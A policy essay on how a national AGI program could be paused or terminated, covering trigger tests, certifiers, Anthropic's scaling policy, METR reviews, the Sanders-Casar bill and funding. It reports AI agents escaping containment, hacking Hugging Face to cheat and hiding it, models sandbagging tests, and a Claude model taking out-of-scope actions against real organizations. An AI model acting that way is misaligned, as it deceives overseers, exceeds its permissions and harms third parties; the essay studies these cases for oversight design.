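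Dangerous capabilities are the easiest of the five to test for in advance, because testers can set the model a task. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that many existing tests cover abilities far below the catastrophic level. She recommends "limit evals", which would check, for example, whether a model can guide an amateur through designing and releasing a biological weapon. These would be expensive, but the results would indicate whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

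An incident trigger should count near misses, because a trigger that requires deaths would stop a program too late. For example, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. In a national program, this would have met the tests for both a serious incident and deception.

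A program should pause after a theft of its model weights. Stopping work would not recover them, but a thief who took one model can probably take the next. Supporters of a race would argue that a rival has caught up and the program must speed up, so the law should set the pause requirement before any theft occurs.

Deception is especially serious because it undermines the other tests. If a model can hide its capabilities, its earlier passes mean little, and testers would have to repeat any safety work it took part in.

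The last trigger, which doesn't require evidence of danger, is researchers' failure to develop reliable tests in time. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that this failure should itself pause work on more capable models.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose officials review a program every three months and 5% of those periods are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous periods but raises an alarm in 10% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 reviews, the test would catch 40 of the 50 dangerous periods and raise false alarms in 95 of the 950 safe ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, would be real. Officials would face a false alarm about every two and a half years.

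A second, independent test of the same quality can make alarms more reliable or catch more dangers, depending on how officials combine the results.

| In 1,000 reviews | One test | Both tests must agree | Either test is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught, out of 50 | 40 | 32 | 48 |
| Dangers missed | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| False alarms | 95 | About 10 | About 180 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 30% | 77% | 21% |

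The invented losses used earlier, 300 for the harm and 20 for stopping, show how strong the evidence for closure needs to be. Closing the program after one alarm avoids an expected loss of about 89 (roughly 30% of 300) but incurs a loss of 20. About 70% of these closures would end a harmless program, so closure is worthwhile only if the benefits lost in such a case are below about 98. If both tests raise an alarm, that limit rises to about 920. Anyone who expects large benefits from AGI should reject closure after a single alarm, but could still accept a short pause.

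That suggests using the tests in sequence. The first alarm pauses the activity, and the second test helps officials decide during the pause whether to close it. Of the 50 dangerous periods, 32 would lead to closure. In eight, officials would pause the activity and then wrongly resume it, and in ten they would never pause it.

This assumes that the two tests fail independently. A model that recognizes tests and underperforms on purpose could pass both, and the second would then add almost nothing. The tests should therefore use different kinds of evidence, such as the model's performance on set tasks and an examination of its internal workings.

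### From a one-hour halt to a board vote

Hastings-Woodhouse has one of the more detailed plans for pausing a program, written for a single US government project to build AGI. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, to give leaders some warning.

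Any technical worker who suspected extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted:

1. The worker contacts a designated senior colleague, who stops the run. This colleague has no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, the worker sends a justification to the compliance and risk teams.
3. If the threat looks credible, the case goes to the project's board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours.
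4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. To resume training, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low.

The model for this is Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production. Someone who opposes the program might stop it for no good reason, but requiring senior approval for any stop longer than about an hour limits the damage.

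The project would also need a safety case and approval from a supermajority of the board before it trained a model, moved to the later stages of training, used the model internally or gave it more access. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so pauses are likely. Supporters of a crash program could fairly object that this requirement would amount to a ban for now. If Congress wants a ban until the science improves, it should say so when it creates the program.

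She also expects a government project to hold to its thresholds better than companies do, because it would have no domestic competitors. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants a program in order to race China. The pressure to relax a threshold would then come from China's progress instead of a rival company's.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project had something like a termination trigger. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen, which could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project. Compton recalled in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that the two agreed nobody should build a bomb unless the physicists could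 firmly conclude that it would not ignite the air or the sea.

Hans Bethe soon found that Teller's calculation rested on bad assumptions and judged the reaction impossible. The work continued, and the first test took place in July 1945. A formal report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller is dated 1946. They calculated that a burning patch of air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, though they called further work "highly desirable". A 1959 magazine interview with Compton gave the acceptable risk as about three in a million, but Bethe denied that the physicists had ever believed in odds like that.

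Compton's rule, like the fifth trigger in the table, put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed. It was workable because physicists had a theory they could use to answer the question. AI developers have no equivalent theory of when a model will escape control, so their evidence will usually be more like the unreliable tests in the example above. Even predictions based on good theory can be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

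### The pause on virus experiments

On October 17, 2014, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It also asked researchers with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. That summer, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous bird flu virus, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these accidents came from the kind of experiment the administration paused, but they made a laboratory accident easier to imagine.

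The pause stopped 21 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them. It ended on December 19, 2017, after an advisory board had studied the risks and the health department had set up a special review for such grants. Officials needed more than three years to write rules for a handful of projects. The pause applied only to federal funding, so a private laboratory could have continued.

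NIH also used a numerical trigger. In 2016 it accepted that coronavirus experiments by the EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause, on the condition that the researchers stop and report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had disclosed the result in its 2018 progress report. (NIH said these viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it.) The exact threshold did not prevent the dispute, because NIH depended on the researchers to report when a virus exceeded it.

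### What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold?

AI companies have published their own triggers since 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first, and its original policy was in effect a promise to stop if safety work fell behind. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* barred Anthropic from deploying or even storing a model that had passed a capability threshold until the company had put stronger safeguards in place and retested the model.

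Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The new version separates the company's own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay a very capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, until its own measures match theirs. Both conditions depend on facts about competitors that may be hard to establish.

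The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An Anthropic insider replies in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Both can be right, and the dispute shows that a trigger is weak when its owner can rewrite it.

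One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI that speeds up AI research. The company would meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observed or expected progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

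On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not appear to have crossed the threshold.

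The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy's planned measures at this threshold are:

- logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats;
- ambitious research on protecting model weights;
- systematic checks of Claude's behavior and goals;
- an internal team that finds weaknesses in the safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do; and
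- public reports on all of this, with outside review.

Anthropic had already completed one of these, the internal testing goal, on October 6, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). In the filing, the company said only that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more reports.

Twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would slow down by waiting 14 days before using any new leading model to help build better ones. He had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The training delay was mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment,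 according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The declaration may have influenced these decisions, but the policy did not require them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps toward laws he would like to see. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he states this only as an intention and gives no test for reaching that conclusion.

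Acting on a forecast was still sensible, because measurements of progress arrive after the research that produced it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. A national program could let a forecast trigger a pause and require observed evidence before closure.

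### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would enact a permanent ban and a temporary pause. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity".

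The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Warning signs are useful because a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had already tried to deceive people, so the bill, read literally, could ban systems that companies use today. Legislators would need to specify how much deception triggers the ban, and in what circumstances.

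The pause in Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban wouldn't depend on any finding of danger. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would begin at once for systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

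This reverses the usual default, because government delay would prolong the pause. If Congress refused to fund the department, the pause might never end. The virus pause lasted over three years even though the agencies already existed, and staffing a new department to regulate a far larger industry could take longer. A deadline for the rules would reduce that risk, but if the pause ended automatically at the deadline, the industry would have a reason to obstruct the rules.

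The bill will very likely lapse when this Congress ends in early January. A later version meant to cover a national AI program should name federal agencies, because American courts normally presume that "person" in a federal law does not include the government.

### Would a legal threshold stay in place?

Critics object that people move triggers when they are close to being met. Anthropic's record gives this some support. It issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard had to withstand, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It revised the AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant.

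Some of these changes were honest corrections. Doubled progress is hard to define, and four months after narrowing the threshold, Anthropic declared it met on evidence it could have called insufficient. The more important change was to what Anthropic had to do in response. Before February 2026, it had promised to stop if its safeguards were not ready, but by November it was mainly committed to producing plans and reports.

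Legislation would have made February's change much harder. As its supporters point out, a company can quickly rewrite its own policy, while amending a law takes both houses of Congress and the president. But Congress also changes its own limits. It raised the cost cap on the James Webb Space Telescope, and the Nunn-McCurdy Act allows officials to set a new baseline after a critical breach. Legislation mostly protects against quiet changes, because a vote in Congress is public.

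A rigid law also causes trouble when the technology changes. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, developers could match today's 10<sup>25</sup>-operation models in five years with about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. That is less than half a percent of the bill's limit, so the threshold would no longer cover the kind of models it was written for.

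Congress could avoid this by writing the five kinds of finding and their consequences into law and leaving the tests and thresholds to a technical body. That body could tighten a threshold immediately, but it would have to publish its reasons and give Congress 90 days to object before loosening one. It could not loosen a threshold while a model was under review for crossing it.

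## Who decides that a termination trigger has been met?

A termination trigger takes effect only after someone declares that its condition has been met. The law has to name the person or body that makes this declaration, called a certification. The evidence will probably be secret, technical and disputed, and the people who understand it best will usually work for the program.

### Seven possible certifiers

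A good certifier can see the secret evidence, understand it, judge it without a stake in the program and keep the job after giving an unwelcome answer, but every candidate falls short on at least one of these.

| Certifier | Access to secret evidence | Technical skill | Independence from the program's success | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program director | Full | High | None | None |
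| Cabinet secretary | Full | Relies on staff | Low | None |
| President | Full | Relies on advisers | Low | Very strong |
| Legislative committee | Partial, since agencies decide what to show | Low without expert staff | Mixed | Strong, except against voters |
| Standing expert board | As much as its law provides | High | High if members have no stake | Uncertain |
| Court | What the parties file | Low | High | Very strong |
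| Foreign or international inspectors | Least | High | High, though some may favor a rival | Strong, but the host can expel them |

A program's director would hear of a danger first and could act fastest, but certifying the danger might end the director's own program. AI companies are in a similar position when they assess their own models. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filtering for chemical and biological risks. Insiders can also interpret the evidence too favorably. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to a misconfiguration rather than to the model's goals. Anthropic later walked this back,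 and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

Unlike a safety team, a cabinet secretary or president can weigh the danger against the threat from a rival country. But they have probably promised the public that the program would win.

In the United States, a congressional committee could investigate and subpoena witnesses, but its finding that a trigger had been met could not bind the executive branch. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can do so only by passing a law, which both houses must approve and the president can veto. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court also barred Congress from giving executive decisions to an official it can remove, such as the head of its audit office.

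Judges are well protected from political pressure, but they usually can't act until someone sues, and an outsider could hardly sue over a test result they have never seen. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows that judges can handle secret evidence, though it mostly hears only the government's side. A court would be more useful for forcing an official to make an overdue decision than for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

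International inspectors have sometimes been right when powerful governments were wrong. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq. The United States invaded that month, and its own investigators later found no such program either. But inspectors need the host government's permission to work, and North Korea had expelled the same agency's inspectors less than three months earlier.

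Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively proposes giving the leaders of nine founding countries access to kill switches in the project's data centers. An expert committee would rule, if necessary, on whether the project had reached AGI. If any one country could use the switches alone, a 2% yearly chance of a mistaken or self-interested shutdown by each would mean a 17% chance of at least one in any given year (1 − 0.98⁹). The voting rules would give the other countries less protection, because the US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision. Halting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions that need two-thirds, although deploying a model is.

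### What happens if the certifier is silent?

The law can let a program continue until someone certifies that it is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on critics. Or it can stop the program unless someone certifies that it is safe, which puts the burden on the people running it. American drug law takes the second approach by barring companies from selling a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

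The choice matters most when the certifier issues no decision, whether because the evidence is unclear, the board has no members or an official is stalling. We can see this with the single test from the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 reviews fall in dangerous periods and 950 in safe ones. We assume that the certifier follows the test whenever it issues a decision.

| How often the certifier decides | Continue unless someone certifies danger | Stop unless someone certifies safety |
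|---|---|---|
| Always | Stops 40 dangerous and 95 safe periods | Stops 40 dangerous and 95 safe periods |
| Half the time | Stops 20 dangerous and about 48 safe periods | Stops 45 dangerous and about 520 safe periods |
| Never | Stops nothing | Stops everything |

If the certifier always decides, the two rules give the same result. If the certifier decides only half the time, the first rule misses most of the dangers and the second halts more than half of the harmless work. Supporters of a crash program would find the second rule intolerable unless the certifier had a deadline and enough staff to meet it.

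The law must also specify how sure the certifier has to be. After one alarm in this example, the chance of real danger is about 30%. If the certifier must find danger more likely than not, training continues. If the certifier must be 95% sure that the work is safe, the same alarm stops it. After a clean test, the chance of danger is only about 1%, so training could proceed under either standard. If the law shifted the burden of proof but required only that safety be more likely than not, training would still continue after the alarm.

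Companies have an interest in both choices. Mowshowitz reports that Calvin also complains that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seems to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block an AI system's development or deployment.

The default also affects who gains from delay. If the program continues by default, its managers gain by answering questions slowly. Stopping by default would give them a reason to produce evidence quickly, but it would also let opponents in the Senate halt the program by refusing to confirm the board's members.

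### What presidents certified about Pakistan

Congress applied a stop-by-default rule to Pakistan in 1985. The Pressler amendment barred aid and military sales to Pakistan unless the president certified each fiscal year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Ronald Reagan certified this four times and George H. W. Bush once, in October 1989.

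Both presidents had good evidence that Pakistan was building a bomb. In a 1983 paper, the State Department cited "unambiguous evidence" of an active weapons program and concluded that China was helping it. In 1984 Reagan wrote to Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, asking him not to enrich uranium beyond 5%, far below the level a bomb needs. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, warned the White House in June 1986 that Zia had lied about this and would conclude that he could get away with it. In 1987 Zia told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. US agents arrested a man that July for trying to buy special steel for Pakistan's enrichment program, and Reagan certified again in December.

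These certifications may have been literally true. The test under the amendment was whether Pakistan possessed a device, and officials could say it didn't as long as they believed it had not put the parts together. In 1984, senators had considered a stricter version that would also have required the president to certify that Pakistan wasn't developing a device. The administration opposed it, and the Pressler wording was the compromise. In his last certification, in 1988, Reagan warned Congress that the judgment might become difficult or impossible to make with any certainty.

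The presidents also had a strong reason to sign. Pakistan was the main route for American weapons to the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet Union, and a refusal would have ended the aid that kept Pakistan cooperative. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush did not certify, and aid worth more than $500 million a year stopped, along with deliveries of F-16 fighters. By then American intelligence also believed that Pakistan had taken the last steps toward a weapon. Because the evidence and American interests changed at about the same time, it is hard to say which led Bush to withhold certification.

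The default eventually worked. Bush only had to leave a letter unsigned, without accusing Pakistan of anything or winning a vote in Congress. But for five years the rule was weak because the person who had to certify would also have faced the consequences of refusing. The defense secretary's power to certify an over-budget weapon has the same flaw.

A trigger based on whether an AI program "possesses" a model able to escape human control would invite the same hair-splitting, since officials could say that the model had escaped control only in a test. A safer trigger would be an earlier and more observable step, such as a model disabling its monitoring in any test.

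Congress could also require the certifier to attach the technical staff's unedited assessment, so that legislators could see where the two differed. Staff who objected would need protection. In 1989 the Pentagon gave notice of dismissal to Richard Barlow, an analyst who had complained that officials were misleading Congress about Pakistan's nuclear capability. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent channel for an AGI project's technical staff, in which a surrogate argues the case so that the objector can stay anonymous. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that sends intelligence alerts ahead of other messages. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

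### Boards with empty seats

A standing board could take over the job of certifying that a trigger has been met from officials who need the program to succeed. The Energy Department, which runs the Genesis Mission, already has such a board for its nuclear weapons sites, though not for AI. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 after years of safety failures at those sites. It has five seats and a technical staff, including inspectors who work at the main sites.

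The safety board can investigate, hold hearings and make formal recommendations, but it cannot close a building. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation also goes to the president, who makes the decision. Secretaries have usually accepted the board's recommendations, which suggests that having to answer publicly influences them. But in 2019 the Energy Department rejected a recommendation about the danger from tritium releases at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the board could not overrule it.

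In 2018 the department also issued an order restricting the safety board's access to information, staff and facilities. Congress responded in late 2019 by strengthening the board's legal right to that access. The board's chairman had proposed abolishing the board a year before the order.

In January 2014, the five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not authorize the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records and that the program should end. The agency kept collecting the records for another 22 months, until the reform Congress passed in 2015 took effect. The board's findings gave reformers an authoritative argument, but a 22-month delay would be far too long with a dangerous AI model.

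Both boards need three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the privacy board's three Democrats, leaving it with one member. A federal judge ruled two of the dismissals illegal that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the case. The nuclear safety board also fell below its quorum in 2025 as members left and nobody replaced them. Staff can continue much of their work without a quorum, but they can't issue the formal findings that require a board vote.

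Both boards lost members, but the work they were supposed to oversee continued because the law doesn't require it to stop when a board can't act. If an AI program had to pause whenever its board lacked a quorum, the president would want to fill the seats. The president might fill them with loyalists, so the law should set technical qualifications and let members stay until their successors take office.

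Legal protection from dismissal is unreliable, since the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to remove agency heads in recent years. A more robust rule might pause the activity under review if the president removed a member of the review body during the review, and keep it paused until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The president could still fire any member, but doing so would no longer speed up the program.

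### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Government boards have little record of judging advanced AI, but private evaluators have some. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests leading models and reviews companies' claims about them. In May 2026, it found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was that Anthropic relied on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered poor evidence about the overall level of risk.

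The next review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mostly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

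This difference would matter to a certifier. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, its successor may be safe too. But the certification should expire when the next model arrives if the current one is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much harm.

METR had much better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, with about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw internal data on unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

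Anthropic and the evaluators at METR disagreed about a number close to a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the dispute was about whether Anthropic had crossed its early warning line. Certifiers will often face similar questions, in which a small difference in wording decides whether a legal consequence follows.

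Most of METR's team concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed "already" crossed, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its assessment, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the outside review had some influence.

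METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could not check it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, did not rely on any important redacted evidence apart from what it noted.

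A national AI program would have even more information to keep secret, so its certifier should publish a conclusion and also report to people cleared to read the full evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what METR saw. For a government program, the law could require the certifier to deliver its unredacted findings to named committees within days.

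Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, lacks independence and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Amodei had compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak on one important point, because bank supervisors have legal powers and METR works by invitation. METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which is evidence of independent judgment. But none of them forced the company to stop anything, so nobody knows whether the arrangement would survive one that did.

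### What can government AI institutes examine or stop?

Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a ministry, has some of the strongest technical staff of any government body working on AI. It was set up without legal powers to demand a model or block its release, so it depends on companies' cooperation. Its American counterpart, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, also began by testing models under voluntary agreements.

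Voluntary access can still produce important findings. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute, which published its own report in August 2026, had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice until it changed its approach after the test. Certifiers can cause incidents too, so their laboratories need the same containment rules as the program's own.

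The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allowed the EU's AI Office to enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, as well as research before a model reaches the market. A secret government program could fall under both exclusions.

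For a national AI program, an institute could supply the testers while a separate board certifies whether a termination trigger has been met. The institute would need a legal right to test every model before its first internal use, and a budget that the program doesn't control.

### Should experts be able to end a security program?

Critics can reasonably object that nobody elected these experts. A board of computer scientists may know how often a model deceives its overseers, but not how much danger the country would face if China built a stronger one first. Its members might also be too cautious, since the public would blame them for allowing a disaster but probably not for preventing a benefit.

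Governments let unelected officials make major decisions. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) lists three examples that former congressman Brad Carson gave in a debate over restricting large training runs: the Federal Reserve, the FDA and the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The committee is the closest to a security program, but its members are mostly cabinet officials and only the president can block a deal. None of the three bodies can shut down a project that the president considers vital to national defense.

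Part of the objection no longer applies if the board certifies facts, such as whether hired attackers obtained a copy of the model weights, and Congress decides in advance what follows from them. Whether a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe is acceptable is a political question, so Congress should set that limit itself instead of asking experts to judge whether the risk is "acceptably low".

Elected officials could also keep the power to override a certification by vote. The United States has closed military bases in roughly this way. In each of five rounds between 1988 and 2005, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close. Once the administration had accepted the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. Congress never did, and more than 350 installations closed. In 2005 the House voted down such a resolution by 324 to 85.

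Base closures were an easier case, because most members had no threatened base in their district and closing the others saved money. The supporters of a single large AI program would all be on the same side. The administration also had to accept the commission's list first, and a president who sponsored the AI program might simply refuse. An AI version would work better if the certification took effect without the president's approval:

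1. The board has 14 days to rule on a reported finding. The activity in question pauses meanwhile.
2. If the board certifies danger, misses the deadline or lacks a quorum, the pause continues.
3. The president may send Congress a classified case for resuming, including what the delay could cost against a rival.
4. Both houses must vote within 30 days on a resolution that names the finding. If it becomes law, work resumes.
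5. If it fails, the pause lasts until the board certifies that the program has fixed the problem.

The 14- and 30-day limits are illustrative, and together they add up to about six weeks, which is a long time in AI development. Supporters of a race would rather let the president decide alone to resume the work. That would be faster, but it would recreate the Pressler amendment's weakness, because the program's sponsor would decide whether the danger was serious enough to stop the work.

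In a panic, a resolution to override the trigger would be easy to pass. If the House, the Senate and the president each had an independent 95% chance of wanting to continue the program, the resolution would pass about 86% of the time. Requiring a two-thirds vote in each house would make an override harder, though a later Congress could repeal that requirement.

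## How does funding decide whether a program can be stopped?

A certification can halt a training run, but it doesn't end the contracts, leases and loans that support it. Depending on how Congress funded the program, ending those may only require leaving the program out of the next budget, or it may require a new law, a large payment or both.

| Form of funding | What it provides | Who can stop it |
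|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Money that agencies must commit within one fiscal year | Congress, by not renewing it |
| Multiyear or no-year money | Money that stays available for several years, or until agencies spend it | Congress, by a law taking back what remains |
| Advance appropriation | Money approved now for a later year | Congress, by a law cancelling it |
| Mandatory funding | Money provided by a law outside the yearly budget | Congress, by amending that law |
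| Multiyear contract | One contract for several years' work | The agency, or Congress by withholding a year's money; the government may owe a penalty up to a ceiling |
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay a builder's lenders if the builder can't | Nobody, in practice, once the loan is made |
| Purchase commitment | A promise to buy a set amount of computing or power | The agency, at whatever price the contract sets |

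An agency obligates money when it legally commits to spend it, usually by signing a contract or awarding a grant. Congress can rescind, or take back, money that an agency hasn't yet obligated. Once the money is obligated, the government will generally owe something even if Congress cancels the program. Managers who fear cancellation have a reason to sign contracts early.

### Can Congress commit money years ahead?

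The House committee's 2027 energy spending bill, now before the U.S. Congress, would give the Energy Department's Office of Science $8.525 billion "to remain available until expended". Only the $213 million for administration would expire, in September 2028. Money without an expiry date suits experiments that take years. But if Congress refused an AI program next year's money, that might not stop it, because managers could keep it running on unspent funds.

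Advance appropriations do not guarantee a program's funding, because Congress can later redirect them. The 2021 infrastructure law gave the Energy Department money for several years ahead. In the 2026 budget, Congress moved about $5.2 billion of it to other uses, including $3.1 billion for demonstration nuclear reactors, according to figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) reports that the administration has since asked Congress to cancel another $15.2 billion.

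Mandatory funding has the same weakness. In the 2025 budget law, Congress rescinded energy money left over from the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, after Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers. Supporters of the climate law could have blocked the rescission if they had held even one chamber.

Loan guarantees are much harder to undo. If the government guarantees the loan for a power plant whose only large customer is the government's AI program, cancelling the program could bankrupt the plant and leave the government with the debt. The House bill has a rule against this double exposure, but only for a $100 million fund that supports loans for new types of nuclear reactor. With some exceptions, the rule bars guarantees for projects that federal agencies also expect to support in other ways, such as by buying the electricity.

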